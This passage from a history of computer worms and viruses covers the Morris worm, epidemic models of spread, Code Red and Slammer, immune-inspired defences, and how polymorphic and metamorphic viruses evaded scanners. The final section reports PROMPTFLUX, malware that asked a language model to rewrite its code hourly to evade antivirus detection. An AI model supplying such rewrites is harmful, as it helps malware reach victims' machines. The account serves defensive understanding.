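| 152 | Load average 37, although Forys is still killing worms |

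Between the 32nd and 72nd minutes the load doubled about every 24 minutes. Every arrival also made the machine compile the starter program and build a new copy, so the load doesn't show how many worms were running. Still, the example above would have put fewer than four copies on the machine by the time it became unusable. Either arrivals came faster than seven an hour or the failed checks and slow exits added a good deal, and probably both. Spafford thought the immortal copies were probably the main cause of the overload. Seeley blamed them too, along with the delay before losers quit and the new copies' empty lists. Nobody measured how much each cause contributed. Seeley's group was interested in simulating the worm's population control to find out more.

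The worm also repeatedly attacked machines it could not infect. None of the machines attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were vulnerable, but the university's logs showed 210 attempts in twelve hours.

Eichin and Rochlis attribute the worm's "failure" to reinfection, which overloaded machines and slowed them until their users noticed and fought back. With a working limit on copies, the worm might have spread unnoticed for much longer.

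### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Nobody counted the machines that the worm infected, though many accounts put the number at 6,000, about a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis were at MIT when that number originated, on the evening of 3 November, as a Boston television crew interviewed two of the university's computing managers, James Bruce and Jeffrey Schiller. They said the internet had about 60,000 machines, a figure that Mark Lottor had presented to network engineers the month before, and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines.

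Eichin and Rochlis called that 10% "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that applying it to the whole network gave a possible maximum of 6,000 infected machines, but others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

Later estimates are mostly lower. In his 1989 paper, Spafford put the infected share at less than 5%, or under 3,000 machines. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, his 2003 paper, gives 3,000 to 6,000. Orman writes that the worm infected at least one computer in twenty. Reports from single sites do not settle the total. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down over 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. A Stanford engineer reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's approximately 2,500 Unix machines. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, and a total below 3,000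 looks rather low. The evidence does not allow an estimate much more precise than "a few thousand".

### The cleanup

No one could send the Morris worm a stop signal, so administrators had to clear and protect their machines one at a time. Killing the copies on one machine did little good while its neighbours were infected. MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to remove the worm before calling for help, but its machines kept reinfecting each other.

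Programmers at Berkeley posted the first countermeasures before 6 am on 3 November. They supplied a repair for sendmail and suggested renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. That evening a group at Purdue University confirmed a simpler defence, creating an empty directory with the same name as the worm's program file. Eichin and Rochlis rated both renaming the compiler and creating the directory as effective. Repairing sendmail alone was not enough because the worm had other ways in, as Purdue learned when repaired machines became infected again.

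Many sites switched off their mail or left the network. Disconnecting completely kept the worm out, but it also cut administrators off from the repairs. Switching off mail was worse, because it blocked warnings while the worm could still spread by other routes. One warning came almost directly from Morris, who had telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 am, Sudduth posted an anonymous message with three steps for blocking the worm. Seeley quotes the line "Here is the gist of a message I got: I'm sorry." The message sat for some 20 hours at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis, and few people saw it in time to use it.

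Meanwhile, teams at MIT and Berkeley reconstructed readable code from captured copies of the worm. The MIT team also ran the worm on a small test network to watch its behaviour. They put a bridge between the test machines and the rest of the network but did not disconnect them completely, because their workstations relied on network services and a standalone system would have taken too long to build. By the morning of 4 November both teams had essentially finished. They withheld their reconstructed code because they feared someone would add a destructive line or two and release it again.

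Most machines were back on the internet by 8 November. Some sites stayed off for more than three weeks because they doubted their own security, and network monitors recorded infection attempts from leftover copies until early December.

### Intent and control

Morris almost certainly meant the worm to spread. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, thought an accidental launch unlikely because the worm needed a complicated set of instructions to start, hid itself, and had no mechanism to halt its spread. The code also suggests that Morris did not mean to destroy anything. Spafford compared three independent reconstructions of the code, which agreed on all but minor details, and found that the worm deleted no files except its own and sent no stolen information anywhere. He concluded that it was "benign in intent", provided that Morris had released only one version.

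It is less clear whether Morris meant to overload machines. Eichin and Rochlis took the worm's check for existing copies as proof that he wanted to avoid multiple infections. This is persuasive, since someone who wanted to swamp machines would be unlikely to write a routine for thinning out the copies. It is weaker evidence of goodwill, because a worm meant to stay hidden would need the same routine. Orman thinks Morris designed it to be everywhere and go unnoticed. Eichin and Rochlis also noticed that the program still contained the plain names of its routines, which a careful author would have disguised. They thought this gave some support to the idea that Morris released it too early.

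Spafford was more suspicious in 1989 than he had been a few weeks after the attack. He said Morris might have meant to clog the internet, and mentioned comments in the recovered code that, according to Cornell's inquiry, suggested something more sinister. By 2003 he thought Morris's later conduct tended to support the claim of good intentions, but that the full motive was still a mystery because Morris had never explained it in public.

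The Xerox worm did useful work on machines whose users had accepted it, and it still ran away. Shoch and Hupp stopped it because they had a way to reach every copy at once. Morris could not stop his copies or, as Orman points out, follow their progress. His code contained a routine apparently meant to make about one copy in fifteen send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything, and Seeley suspected that it was only a decoy. Even if the routine had worked, it would have reported where copies were without giving anyone a way to stop them.

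Hiding the worm from administrators also made it harder to control. Spafford guessed that Morris added the one-in-seven exception so that nobody could trick the copies into quitting. That exception was probably the main reason machines filled up. Morris could perhaps have included a stop command that only he could send, but there is no sign that he tried.

The courts did not treat good intentions as a defence. Prosecutors charged Morris with a felony under the federal computer fraud law. In his 1989 paper, Spafford had singled out a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes losses of $1,000 or more in a year, where "intentionally" applies to the access, not the loss. At his trial in Syracuse, Morris admitted writing and releasing the worm but argued that he had not meant to cause damage and that the damage fell below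 the legal threshold. The court found him guilty on 22 January 1990. An appeals court upheld the verdict, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Spafford reports a sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of a little over $10,000, with no prison time. Cornell suspended Morris and later refused to readmit him. He finished a doctorate at Harvard in 1999 and became a professor at MIT.

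### Lessons, and how many of them lasted

About 50 people met in Baltimore on 8 November to review the attack. They concluded that informal contacts among Unix programmers, rather than any official body, had stopped the worm, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. After another break-in at the end of the month, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team was responsible for only two of the networks that made up the internet.

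Eichin and Rochlis argued that defences belonged on individual machines, because the network itself had worked as it should. They also thought variety was a protection, since most machines on the internet ran systems the worm could not infect. Spafford disagreed at first, writing in 1989 that encouraging incompatible software just to stop the next worm was an inappropriate reaction, because it would make communication harder without keeping out a determined attacker.

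In his 2003 retrospective, Spafford gave more credit to variety, explaining the worm's limited reach, at most 10% of machines, by the number of different operating systems in use. By 2003 there was much less variety, and most machines belonged to people with little or no training in running them. The kinds of flaw that Morris had used were still common. Machines still trusted each other too readily, suppliers still shipped software with risky options switched on, and more than a quarter of newly reported flaws came from programs that, like finger in 1988, accepted more data than they had room for. The response team had not solved the problem of getting repairs to people in time. Administrators often learned of new attacks from mailing lists or newspapers, as they had in 1988, although the Slammer worm of January 2003 had shown how little time they might have to react.

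## How far self-copying code spreads, and defences modelled on immunity

The estimate of how fast the Morris worm multiplied did not account for people removing copies. Removal makes little difference in the first few hours, but viruses on floppy disks spread over months, and users kept finding and deleting them. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published a model that included both copying and removal, which they adapted from epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations.

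### The epidemic threshold

In the simplest version of the model, every machine is either infected or healthy, and any machine can infect any other. An infected machine passes the virus on at rate b, and someone finds the virus and cleans the machine at rate d. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. If i is the share of machines infected, it changes at the rate

di/dt = b × i × (1 − i) − d × i

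The factor (1 − i) is there because reinfecting an infected machine adds nothing. While i is small, the outbreak grows at a rate of about b − d. If b is below d, it dies out. If b is above d, it grows until new infections balance removals, at i = 1 − d/b. The point where b equals d is the epidemic threshold.

If b is 0.2 a day and d is 0.1 a day, an infected machine initially infects another every five days and stays infected for ten, so it infects about two others before someone cleans it. The outbreak at first grows at 0.1 a day, doubling in about seven days (ln 2 / 0.1), and eventually levels off at half of all machines. If it starts with one machine in a thousand, it reaches a quarter of them after about two months. Raising the removal rate d above 0.2 a day would end the outbreak, even if machines remained just as easy to infect.

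A virus above the threshold can still die out by chance, as White, Kephart and Chess (1995) point out in *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective*. In the example, an outbreak that starts on a single machine has a 50% chance (d/b) of dying out before it becomes established.

People mostly swapped floppy disks with the same few colleagues, so it was unrealistic to assume that any machine could infect any other. Once a virus had infected such a group, most of its further contacts were with machines that already had it, and only machines at the edge of the outbreak infected new ones. White, Kephart and Chess found that growth could then be very slow, even roughly linear.

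### What IBM counted

IBM tested these ideas against records of virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs in large organisations. An incident began when a virus got in from outside and included every machine infected before the cleanup. Kephart and White (1992), in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, report that the average incident involved 3.4 PCs while the organisations were introducing antivirus software, user training and central reporting. In 1991, with these measures in place, the average was 1.6. Most of the improvement came from preventing large incidents. Incidents of more than five PCs accounted for 59% of infected machines in the earlier period, but only 19% in 1991.

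Viruses spread so little inside these organisations that Kephart and White judged them below the epidemic threshold. Nearly every new incident therefore had to come from outside, so the number of incidents indicated how common viruses were in the rest of the world. In the last quarter of 1991, about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus from outside. White, Kephart and Chess gave about the same rate in 1995.

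Popular predictions were much higher. In 1991 Peter Tippett forecast that every virus would spread exponentially until it had infected about 20% of computers. Kephart and White showed how easily a short run of data could suggest exponential growth. Their figures for the first three quarters of 1990 fitted a doubling time of 4.7 months, which implied a ninefold rise in incidents by the end of 1991. The actual rise was 2.5-fold. By then the doubling time had lengthened to 12 months, and a straight line fitted the data better than an exponential curve.

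Other exaggerations came from misread surveys. The New York Times reported that 63% of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus, but the survey had measured the share of organisations with at least one incident. Larger organisations are much more likely to have one. At a rate of 0.42 incidents a year per 1,000 PCs, an organisation with 100 PCs has a 4% chance of an incident and one with 10,000 has a 98.5% chance. Kephart and White estimated that the public heard the problem was about 1,000 times worse than it was. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) blamed the antivirus industry's marketing for such confusion.

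The most public failed prediction was about the Michelangelo virus, which overwrote parts of the hard disk on 6 March. Before that date in 1992, news reports predicted that it would wipe hundreds of thousands of machines, and later millions. IBM had estimated that it would destroy the data on about as many machines as ordinary disk failures would that day. In most places it was hard to find even one confirmed case. So many people checked their computers that reports of all viruses rose sharply, and they found an older virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

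According to Kephart and White, the numbers were low mainly because many viruses were below the threshold and local sharing slowed the spread of the successful ones. Of more than 700 viruses in IBM's collection, only 15–20% had ever appeared in an incident, most of them once or twice.

Changes in computers also pushed some viruses below the threshold. Stoned could spread only on 5.25-inch disks and declined as people moved to 3.5-inch drives, a shift that lowers b in the model. Viruses that infected program files often stopped Microsoft's Windows 3 from starting, so users had to remove them even if they did not know what was wrong. This raises d, and the share of incidents caused by such viruses fell from about half to about a tenth. White, Kephart and Chess, who also developed antivirus software, concluded that such software had worked well inside organisations but had not caused the worldwide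 changes.

IBM's organisations were better defended than homes and universities, so their figures may understate how common viruses were elsewhere. Kephart and White converted the results of the misreported survey to a rate of 0.82 incidents per 1,000 PCs for the third quarter of 1991. This was close to their own figure of 0.90, but they warned that the agreement could be a coincidence.

### Networks with hubs

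The simple model produces a very low level of infection only if the two rates almost match. For a virus to level off at one machine in 1,000, d must be 99.9% of b. One virus might meet this condition by chance, but it is hard to believe that most successful viruses did. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) proposed that the shape of the network explained the low infection levels.

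Of 814 viruses reported between 1996 and 2000, many disappeared within two months. The rest declined with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses in disk start-up areas and documents, and six to nine months for viruses in program files. Antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks, but many people did not use it, so the viruses survived.

In a scale-free network, most machines have few links but a few hubs have very many. If every machine in a network has k links, the threshold is λ = 1/k, where λ is the infection rate along each link divided by the removal rate. If k varies between machines, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's equations give a threshold equal to the average of k divided by the average of k². Hubs make the average of k² very large, and in an ideal scale-free network it grows without limit as the network gets bigger, so the threshold falls towards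 zero. A virus that follows links soon reaches a hub, which infects many neighbours and catches the virus again from them after each cleanup.

Weak viruses can therefore persist, but only at very low levels. The infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where m is the number of links each machine makes when it joins the network. The simulations used m = 3, which gives an average of six links per machine. At λ = 0.05, about 0.25% of machines stay infected. If every machine had exactly six links, the threshold would be 1/6 and the same virus would die out.

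Later mathematical work supported the finding that hubs help infections spread, but qualified the claim that networks with large hubs have no threshold. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) proved in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* that the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, even for some networks with less extreme hubs, where approximate calculations had predicted a positive one. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) showed in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* that the threshold for any given network depends on its leading eigenvalue, a number that measures how well connected it is. A finite network therefore has a threshold, though large hubs can make it very small.

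Hubs are a less certain explanation for the viruses of the early 1990s. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred from the similar lifetimes of disk viruses and other viruses that people swapped floppy disks in a scale-free pattern, but they did not measure the swapping. One in 1,000 may also be the wrong figure to explain, since IBM's version counted new incidents per quarter in well-defended organisations, not the share of the world's machines that were infected.

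In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani conclude that when a network has hubs, protecting machines at random fails even if it covers an unrealistically large share of them, so defenders have to protect the hubs.

### Code Red and Slammer

Worms that attacked machines directly over the internet spread far faster than viruses on disks.

| | Doubling time | Extent |
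|---|---|---|
| PC viruses, 1991 | About a year, for incidents from all viruses together | About 1 in 1,000 of IBM's monitored PCs infected from outside in the last quarter |
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | About 37 minutes | 359,104 machines in about 13 hours |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | About 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 machines, most within 10 minutes |

Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, measured Code Red's spread by watching a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody had any reason to contact these addresses, so the machines that tried were probably infected. At its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

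The published doubling times for the Code Red and Slammer worms seem to be the time one copy took to infect one more machine. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, gives a fitted growth rate of 1.6 an hour, or one new infection per copy about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), estimates seven new infections per copy per minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. Since new copies start spreading at once, the total at these rates would double in about 26 minutes for Code Red and 6 seconds for Slammer.

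The assumption that any machine can infect any other was wrong for floppy disks but nearly right for both worms, because they picked addresses at random. Removal was also too slow to matter, so d was close to zero. In that case the model predicts that a worm will infect almost every vulnerable machine, and early growth closely followed the predicted curve. Slammer fell behind it after about three minutes because its own traffic had jammed parts of the network. Unlike Code Red, Slammer sent complete copies of itself without first waiting for each machine to reply.

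Slammer carried no payload, but its traffic alone did a lot of damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and a disrupted emergency call centre near Seattle. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

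Code Red stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to. On 1 August it started again and infected about 275,000 machines in a day, fewer than before, probably because some owners had installed the patch. Restarting a machine removed the worm but not the vulnerability, and some machines were reinfected while their owners were patching them. Moore and colleagues concluded after Slammer that only automatic defences could act in time.

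### An automatic immune system

IBM had been working on automatic defences for years. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), Kephart called viruses the only form of artificial life that had measurably affected society. They were still a manageable nuisance, but he expected trouble because people were writing new ones faster and connecting more computers.

Arnold, Chess and colleagues' IBM patent, *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks* (1995), describes a system that monitors a computer for unusual behaviour and scans for known viruses. If an unknown virus seems to be present, the system releases decoy programs for it to infect. It then compares the infected decoys to find a part of the virus that is unlikely to vary between copies, and extracts from that part a signature, a fixed byte pattern that scanners can then use to recognise the virus.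 This resembles how the body recognises an infection it has fought off before.

In 1995 the complete system was still a prototype. Kephart and colleagues report in *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (1995) that IBM's commercial antivirus product already included another of their inventions, a neural network trained to tell infected programs from clean ones. White, Kephart and Chess wrote that year that parts of the computer immune system worked in the laboratory, but that building one for whole networks would take some time.

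The design suited viruses that spread over months, because even a slow analysis would finish before the virus had got far. It was less suited to worms such as Code Red, which stayed in memory and did not infect other programs, so a decoy program would not have caught it. The method also needed some part of the virus to stay the same in every copy, and virus writers were already working to avoid that.

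### Telling self from other

Stephanie Forrest of the University of New Mexico and her colleagues took a different idea from immunology. The body makes T cells, a kind of immune cell, with random receptors. It destroys those that react to its own proteins and keeps the rest, which can react to almost anything foreign. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues used the same procedure to detect changes in stored data without needing knowledge of any virus.

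The computer divides the data it protects into short strings, called self, and generates random strings as candidate detectors. It rejects any candidate that matches self. It then keeps comparing the remaining detectors with the data, and a match means the data has changed. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory* illustrates this with four-digit strings that match if they agree in two neighbouring positions. Suppose self consists of 1011 and 0111. The candidate 0011 agrees with 1011 in its last three digits, so the computer rejects it. The candidate 0000 matches neither string and becomes a detector. If a virus changes 1011 to 1001, the detector matches the two middle zeros and the computer detects the change. The same detector would miss a change to 1111, so the method needs many detectors.

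Generating enough detectors can take a lot of computation. Suppose that a random candidate has a 1% chance of matching any given string. The computer then needs about 230 detectors for a 90% chance of noticing one changed string. If self has 100 strings, about 37% of candidates survive, so the computer has to generate about 630. If self has 1,000 strings, almost no candidates survive, and it has to generate more than five million. A stricter matching rule, with a 0.1% chance of a match, requires more detectors, about 2,300, but only about 6,300 candidates to protect 1,000 strings. A virus that alters many strings at once is easier to catch than one that alters a single string.

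Forrest and colleagues described their experiments as preliminary, and the experiments did not establish how well the method would protect computers in everyday use. The data must be free of viruses at the start, or the system will treat a virus as self. A legitimate update also changes the data and would set off the alarm. A match shows only that something has changed, so someone still has to identify the virus and remove it. But each machine can generate its own random detectors, so a virus that gets past one machine may not get past the next.

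In 2000, Ackley compared commercial security products to a plastic bubble around a patient with no immune system. Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues wrote in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) that the internet still had no immune system of its own. They imagined computers that check their neighbours for infection and isolate the infected ones, or even break in to repair them. They presented this only as a thought experiment, partly because a computer cannot easily tell whether the infected neighbour it cuts off is a light bulb or a pacemaker.

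## How polymorphic viruses changed their appearance and how scanners caught them

The first viruses that infected programs copied themselves byte for byte, so they were easy to recognise. Researchers chose each signature by hand, looking for a run of instructions found in every copy of the virus and in no other program. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the earliest antivirus programs as little more than text searches that read every program on the disk from start to finish.

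Searching whole programs for hundreds of signatures was slow on the PCs of the time, so antivirus programmers used traits that most viruses shared to narrow the search. Viruses were short, and most attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could find the great majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Almost all viruses also took control at the entry point, where the computer starts executing a program. Later scanners started there too, followed any jumps, and searched only the code they reached.

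Virus writers responded by making their viruses harder to find. Spafford sorted viruses into five generations by sophistication, not date, and Brain already had features of the third and fourth.

| Generation | What the virus does | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Copies itself and does nothing to hide | A longer file or a known byte pattern reveals it |
| Self-recognition | Marks what it has infected, to avoid infecting it again | Scanners can look for the mark, and users can put it on clean systems to keep the virus off |
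| Stealth | Stays in memory, intercepts requests to read the disk and returns clean data | A scanner finds nothing on the disk while the virus is active |
| Armoured | Carries confusing, unnecessary code, or attacks antivirus software | Analysis takes longer, but the virus is larger and easier to notice |
| Polymorphic | Varies its code or its encryption from copy to copy | A simple search for fixed bytes fails |

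Users could get around stealth by starting the computer from a clean disk, which kept the virus out of memory while the scanner ran. Polymorphism was a more lasting problem because it changed the stored copy of the virus.

### Encrypted viruses

An encrypted virus stores most of its code, called the body, in scrambled form. Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting For Metamorphic* names Cascade as one of the first DOS viruses to do this. When someone runs an infected program, a short routine called the decoder unscrambles the body and runs it. Most encrypted viruses use a new key for each copy, so the body looks different every time. Nachenberg illustrates this by shifting letters along the alphabet. With a key of 1, "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT", and with a key of 2 it becomes "XKTWU", so a scanner that searches for "VIRUS" finds neither.

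The decoder cannot be scrambled, because the computer has to execute it first. In these early viruses it was identical in every copy, so researchers took signatures from the decoder instead of the body. Most decoders contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was usually enough for a signature. But a signature that short is more likely to turn up in a harmless program, or in a different virus with a similar decoder. Antivirus companies therefore added a second check. When a scanner found a suspicious decoder, it tried to break the encryption, which was usually simple, and looked for a known virus underneath.

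### Decoders that varied

In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote 1260, one of the first polymorphic viruses. He based it on the published code of an older virus, Vienna, and made its decoder vary at random instead of staying constant.

A decoder can vary because a processor usually offers several ways to do the same thing. For instance, a program can set a counter to zero by storing a zero in it or by subtracting the counter from itself. If a decoder has ten positions and any of four equivalent instructions can go in each, it has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible forms. A list with a 16-byte signature for every form would take 16 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary PC had in 1990, and it would cover only one virus. Two more positions would raise the number of forms to nearly 17 million, with little extra work for the virus's author.

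A scanner can sometimes cover many forms with one signature that ignores the bytes that vary. This works if the remaining bytes stay in the same places, so virus writers also inserted instructions that did nothing, to shift the bytes after them. Some did this carelessly, and Ször and Ferrie found that certain polymorphic viruses varied so little in practice that one such signature was enough.

Memorial, a later virus for Windows 95, could build only 96 different decoders, but some of the antivirus products that Ször and Ferrie tested still missed some copies. To be sure of finding all 96, a researcher had to study in detail how the virus generated them.

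### Mutation engines

In a polymorphic virus, a mutation engine writes a new decoder for each copy, along with a matching routine to scramble the body. Nachenberg points out that these viruses do not really mutate, since random changes would usually break them. The engine is often far more complex than the rest of the virus, and some virus writers spent months on one. Spafford did not count the result as evolution because the copies differ in structure but not in function.

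A Bulgarian virus writer who used the name Dark Avenger gave others the Mutation Engine, or MtE, a module that any author could attach to a virus to make it polymorphic. People who could not have written a polymorphic virus themselves could now release one.

Researchers had begun to deal with MtE by May 1992, when The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) called it "more bark than bite". Joe Wells of the antivirus company Certus had found that he could detect the engine itself, so one good detector would work against every virus that used it. Alan Solomon, a British researcher who had also analysed the engine, did not consider it a threat, though he called polymorphic viruses in general "a major pain".

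Reliable detection took longer. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some of the files infected with MtE viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. They warn that a 10% miss rate can eventually grow to 100% on a single machine, with every program infected and none detected. If a user replaces every flagged file with a clean backup and the missed copies then infect those files again, each round leaves another tenth of the replaced files with an infection that the scanner misses. After n rounds, the undetected share is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes half after seven rounds and reaches 90% after 22. The user can avoid this by replacing all the programs at once, including those the scanner did not flag.

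Testing could not show that a scanner caught every form of a polymorphic virus. In November 1992 a contributor to an online virus forum said that his detection program had found every infected file in a large sample from two MtE viruses, but that he could not tell whether it would catch every mutation. Bontchev agreed that this was impossible to establish.

Some products still missed many polymorphic viruses two years later. *Comparative Review*, a test of antivirus products from about 1994, found that InocuLAN detected 97.4% of standard viruses but only 12.6% of the polymorphic samples. IBM's product scored 99.6% and 55.1%. An older version, dated January 1994 and supplied with an operating system, detected only 10.4% of the polymorphic samples, and the reviewers mostly blamed its age.

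That summer, Watts reported that viruses by a writer known as the Black Baron had hit the UK and changed their appearance with each infection. The Black Baron was Chris Pile, who had also written an engine that others could use. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 1995.

Symantec's 1996 white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* states that antivirus companies often needed days or months to write the detection routine for a single polymorphic virus. According to Nachenberg, who worked at Symantec, these routines also slowed scanners and sometimes misidentified legitimate programs as decoders.

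### Letting the virus decode itself

A decoder can vary, but it has to produce a working virus, and in the polymorphic viruses of the time every copy had the same body. Around 1995, several antivirus companies introduced a technique that relied on this, called generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspect program in a virtual computer, which is simulated in software, so a virus cannot infect anything real while it runs. If the program contains a polymorphic virus, the decoder unscrambles the body in the simulated memory, where the scanner can find it with an ordinary signature. All 1,048,576 forms in the earlier example decode to the same body, so one signature is enough to detect them.

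Nachenberg writes that generic decryption cut the time it took to add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner from days or months to minutes or hours. It also reduced false alarms, because the scanner identified a virus by its complete body instead of by its decoder, which might resemble legitimate code.

A scanner that ran programs in a simulator had to decide when to stop. Most programs are clean and will never decode a virus, however long the scanner runs them. Running each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but few users would wait that long. If the scanner gave up after 15 instructions, a virus could escape by starting with 15 that did nothing. Bistro, a virus from 2000, sometimes began with code that took a simulator millions of steps to run. Nachenberg compares the problem to Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will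 ever finish.

Virus writers could also use instructions that worked only on an older processor. A scanner that simulated a newer processor might fail to decode such a virus, which could still spread among older machines. Simulating every program on each of 20 types of processor would have made scanning too slow to use, so researchers had to write special detectors for these viruses.

### Metamorphic viruses

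A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body, so a scanner that runs it in a virtual computer may never find a constant body to recognize. Ször and Ferrie describe several Windows viruses that rewrote themselves with increasing success.

Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions but changed which registers they used (registers are small storage slots inside a processor). A signature that ignored the register numbers could still find it. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which gave 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Signatures could still detect Ghost, even though it had more than three times as many forms as the decoder example, because the code inside each subroutine was the same in every form.

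Copies of Zperm, also from 2000, had much less in common. The virus scattered jumps and useless instructions through its code and replaced some of the working instructions with equivalents. No signature could match it on disk or in memory.

The virus writer Zombie went further with Zmist in early 2001. Zmist took a program apart, moved pieces of its code aside, inserted itself between them and rebuilt the program so that it still worked. It left the entry point alone, so a scanner that started there might not find it. Because the virus inserted itself at a random location, an infected program sometimes never reached the viral code. Ször and Ferrie called Zmist one of the most complex viruses ever written and were surprised that none of the infected programs crashed in their tests.

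Scanners could still detect such viruses by looking at what the code did. One method split the code into instructions, ignored the jumps and padding, and checked whether the rest appeared in the order the virus needed. Combining this method with a virtual computer made Zmist comparatively easy to detect. ACG, a metamorphic virus for DOS, changed its code but still made the same requests to the operating system with the same values, so a scanner could run the program and watch for those requests.

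Not every company had the tools to do this, and most products still missed ACG from time to time in regular tests. If a scanner could accept new signatures but not new detection procedures, its maker had to release a new version, which could take weeks or months. Fortunately, few users encountered these viruses. Metamorphic viruses for DOS had not become a significant problem, and many complicated viruses had too many bugs to spread. Ször and Ferrie were more worried that someone would build the same techniques into a network worm.

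### Heuristics, integrity checks and false alarms

A signature finds only viruses that someone has already analysed. To find new ones, scanners also used heuristics, which are rules for spotting features typical of viruses. For example, Zmist in its encrypted form makes a program reserve at least 32 kilobytes more memory for data than the data takes up on disk. A scanner can flag programs with this feature, but some legitimate compressed programs have it too.

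Other heuristic scanners ran a program in a virtual computer and checked whether it tried to infect simulated files. Ször and Ferrie thought this very effective for DOS viruses, though Windows was much harder to simulate. A virus could also wait for conditions the simulation did not provide. Some viruses copied themselves only on certain days, and one, Magistr, infected nothing without an active internet connection.

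Integrity checkers look for changes to files instead of for viruses, so polymorphism does not help a virus evade them. Any code the virus adds changes the file, whatever form that code takes. The checker calculates a short number from the contents of each file, stores it, and later calculates it again. If the two numbers differ, the file has changed. Spafford considered this an almost certain way to discover that a virus had altered a file, even if no one had seen the virus before.

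However, the checker cannot distinguish an infection from a legitimate change. Some programs altered their own files whenever they ran or a user saved new settings. Spafford warned that repeated false alarms would lead users to ignore the warnings or switch the checker off. Like the detectors that Forrest and her colleagues based on T cells, an integrity checker has to start with clean files, and it may detect a virus only after the virus has spread. Activity monitors, which watched for suspicious actions such as an attempt to rewrite a disk's start-up area, could act earlier. But a virus could bypass the monitor by starting first, and PCs had no hardware protection to stop a virus from altering the monitor.

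False alarms are a serious problem because infections are rare. If an organisation has 1,000 PCs with 500 programs each, a heuristic that wrongly flags one clean program in 10,000 will raise 50 false alarms. At the rate IBM measured in late 1991, the same organisation would get about one virus from outside every three months. This helps explain why scanners that searched for known viruses remained more popular than heuristics or integrity checkers on their own.

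### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Before any of these viruses appeared, Cohen (1984) had shown in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that perfect detection was impossible. He supposes that someone has written a detector, D, that always correctly identifies whether a program is a virus. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D classifies it as clean, and infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus. D is wrong either way, so no such detector can exist.

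Cohen used the same argument for viruses that change their form. Suppose a program D can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, and two versions of a virus each run D on the pair. If D returns that they are equivalent, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If D returns that they differ, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. Therefore no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Six years before the 1260 virus appeared, Cohen also outlined a virus that added random, useless statements to each copy of itself.

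The first proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Spafford notes that it is trivial to write a detector that never misses an infected program, because it can flag everything. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be detected, although any particular detector can also be evaded. Even the program in the proof poses little practical threat. A scanner could flag it and be technically wrong without harming users, who have no need for a program that would infect their files if the scanner passed it.

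Cohen proposed accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses, and antivirus companies did this. It worked partly because few viruses spread widely. Spafford wrote that dozens of new viruses could appear in a week, but that a somewhat outdated list of signatures was still adequate in most places. Scanners also did not have to catch every copy of a virus to keep it below the epidemic threshold. But if a scanner always misses certain forms of a polymorphic virus, those copies may stay in place and keep producing others.

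### Malware that asks a language model to rewrite it

In June 2025 Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX, malware that used a language model as its mutation engine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the program requested new code from Google's model Gemini to help it evade antivirus software. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour, with instructions to keep the code it needed both to run and to request the next rewrite. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but it used the model only for disguise.

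PROMPTFLUX was an experiment. Its author had switched off a self-updating function and limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

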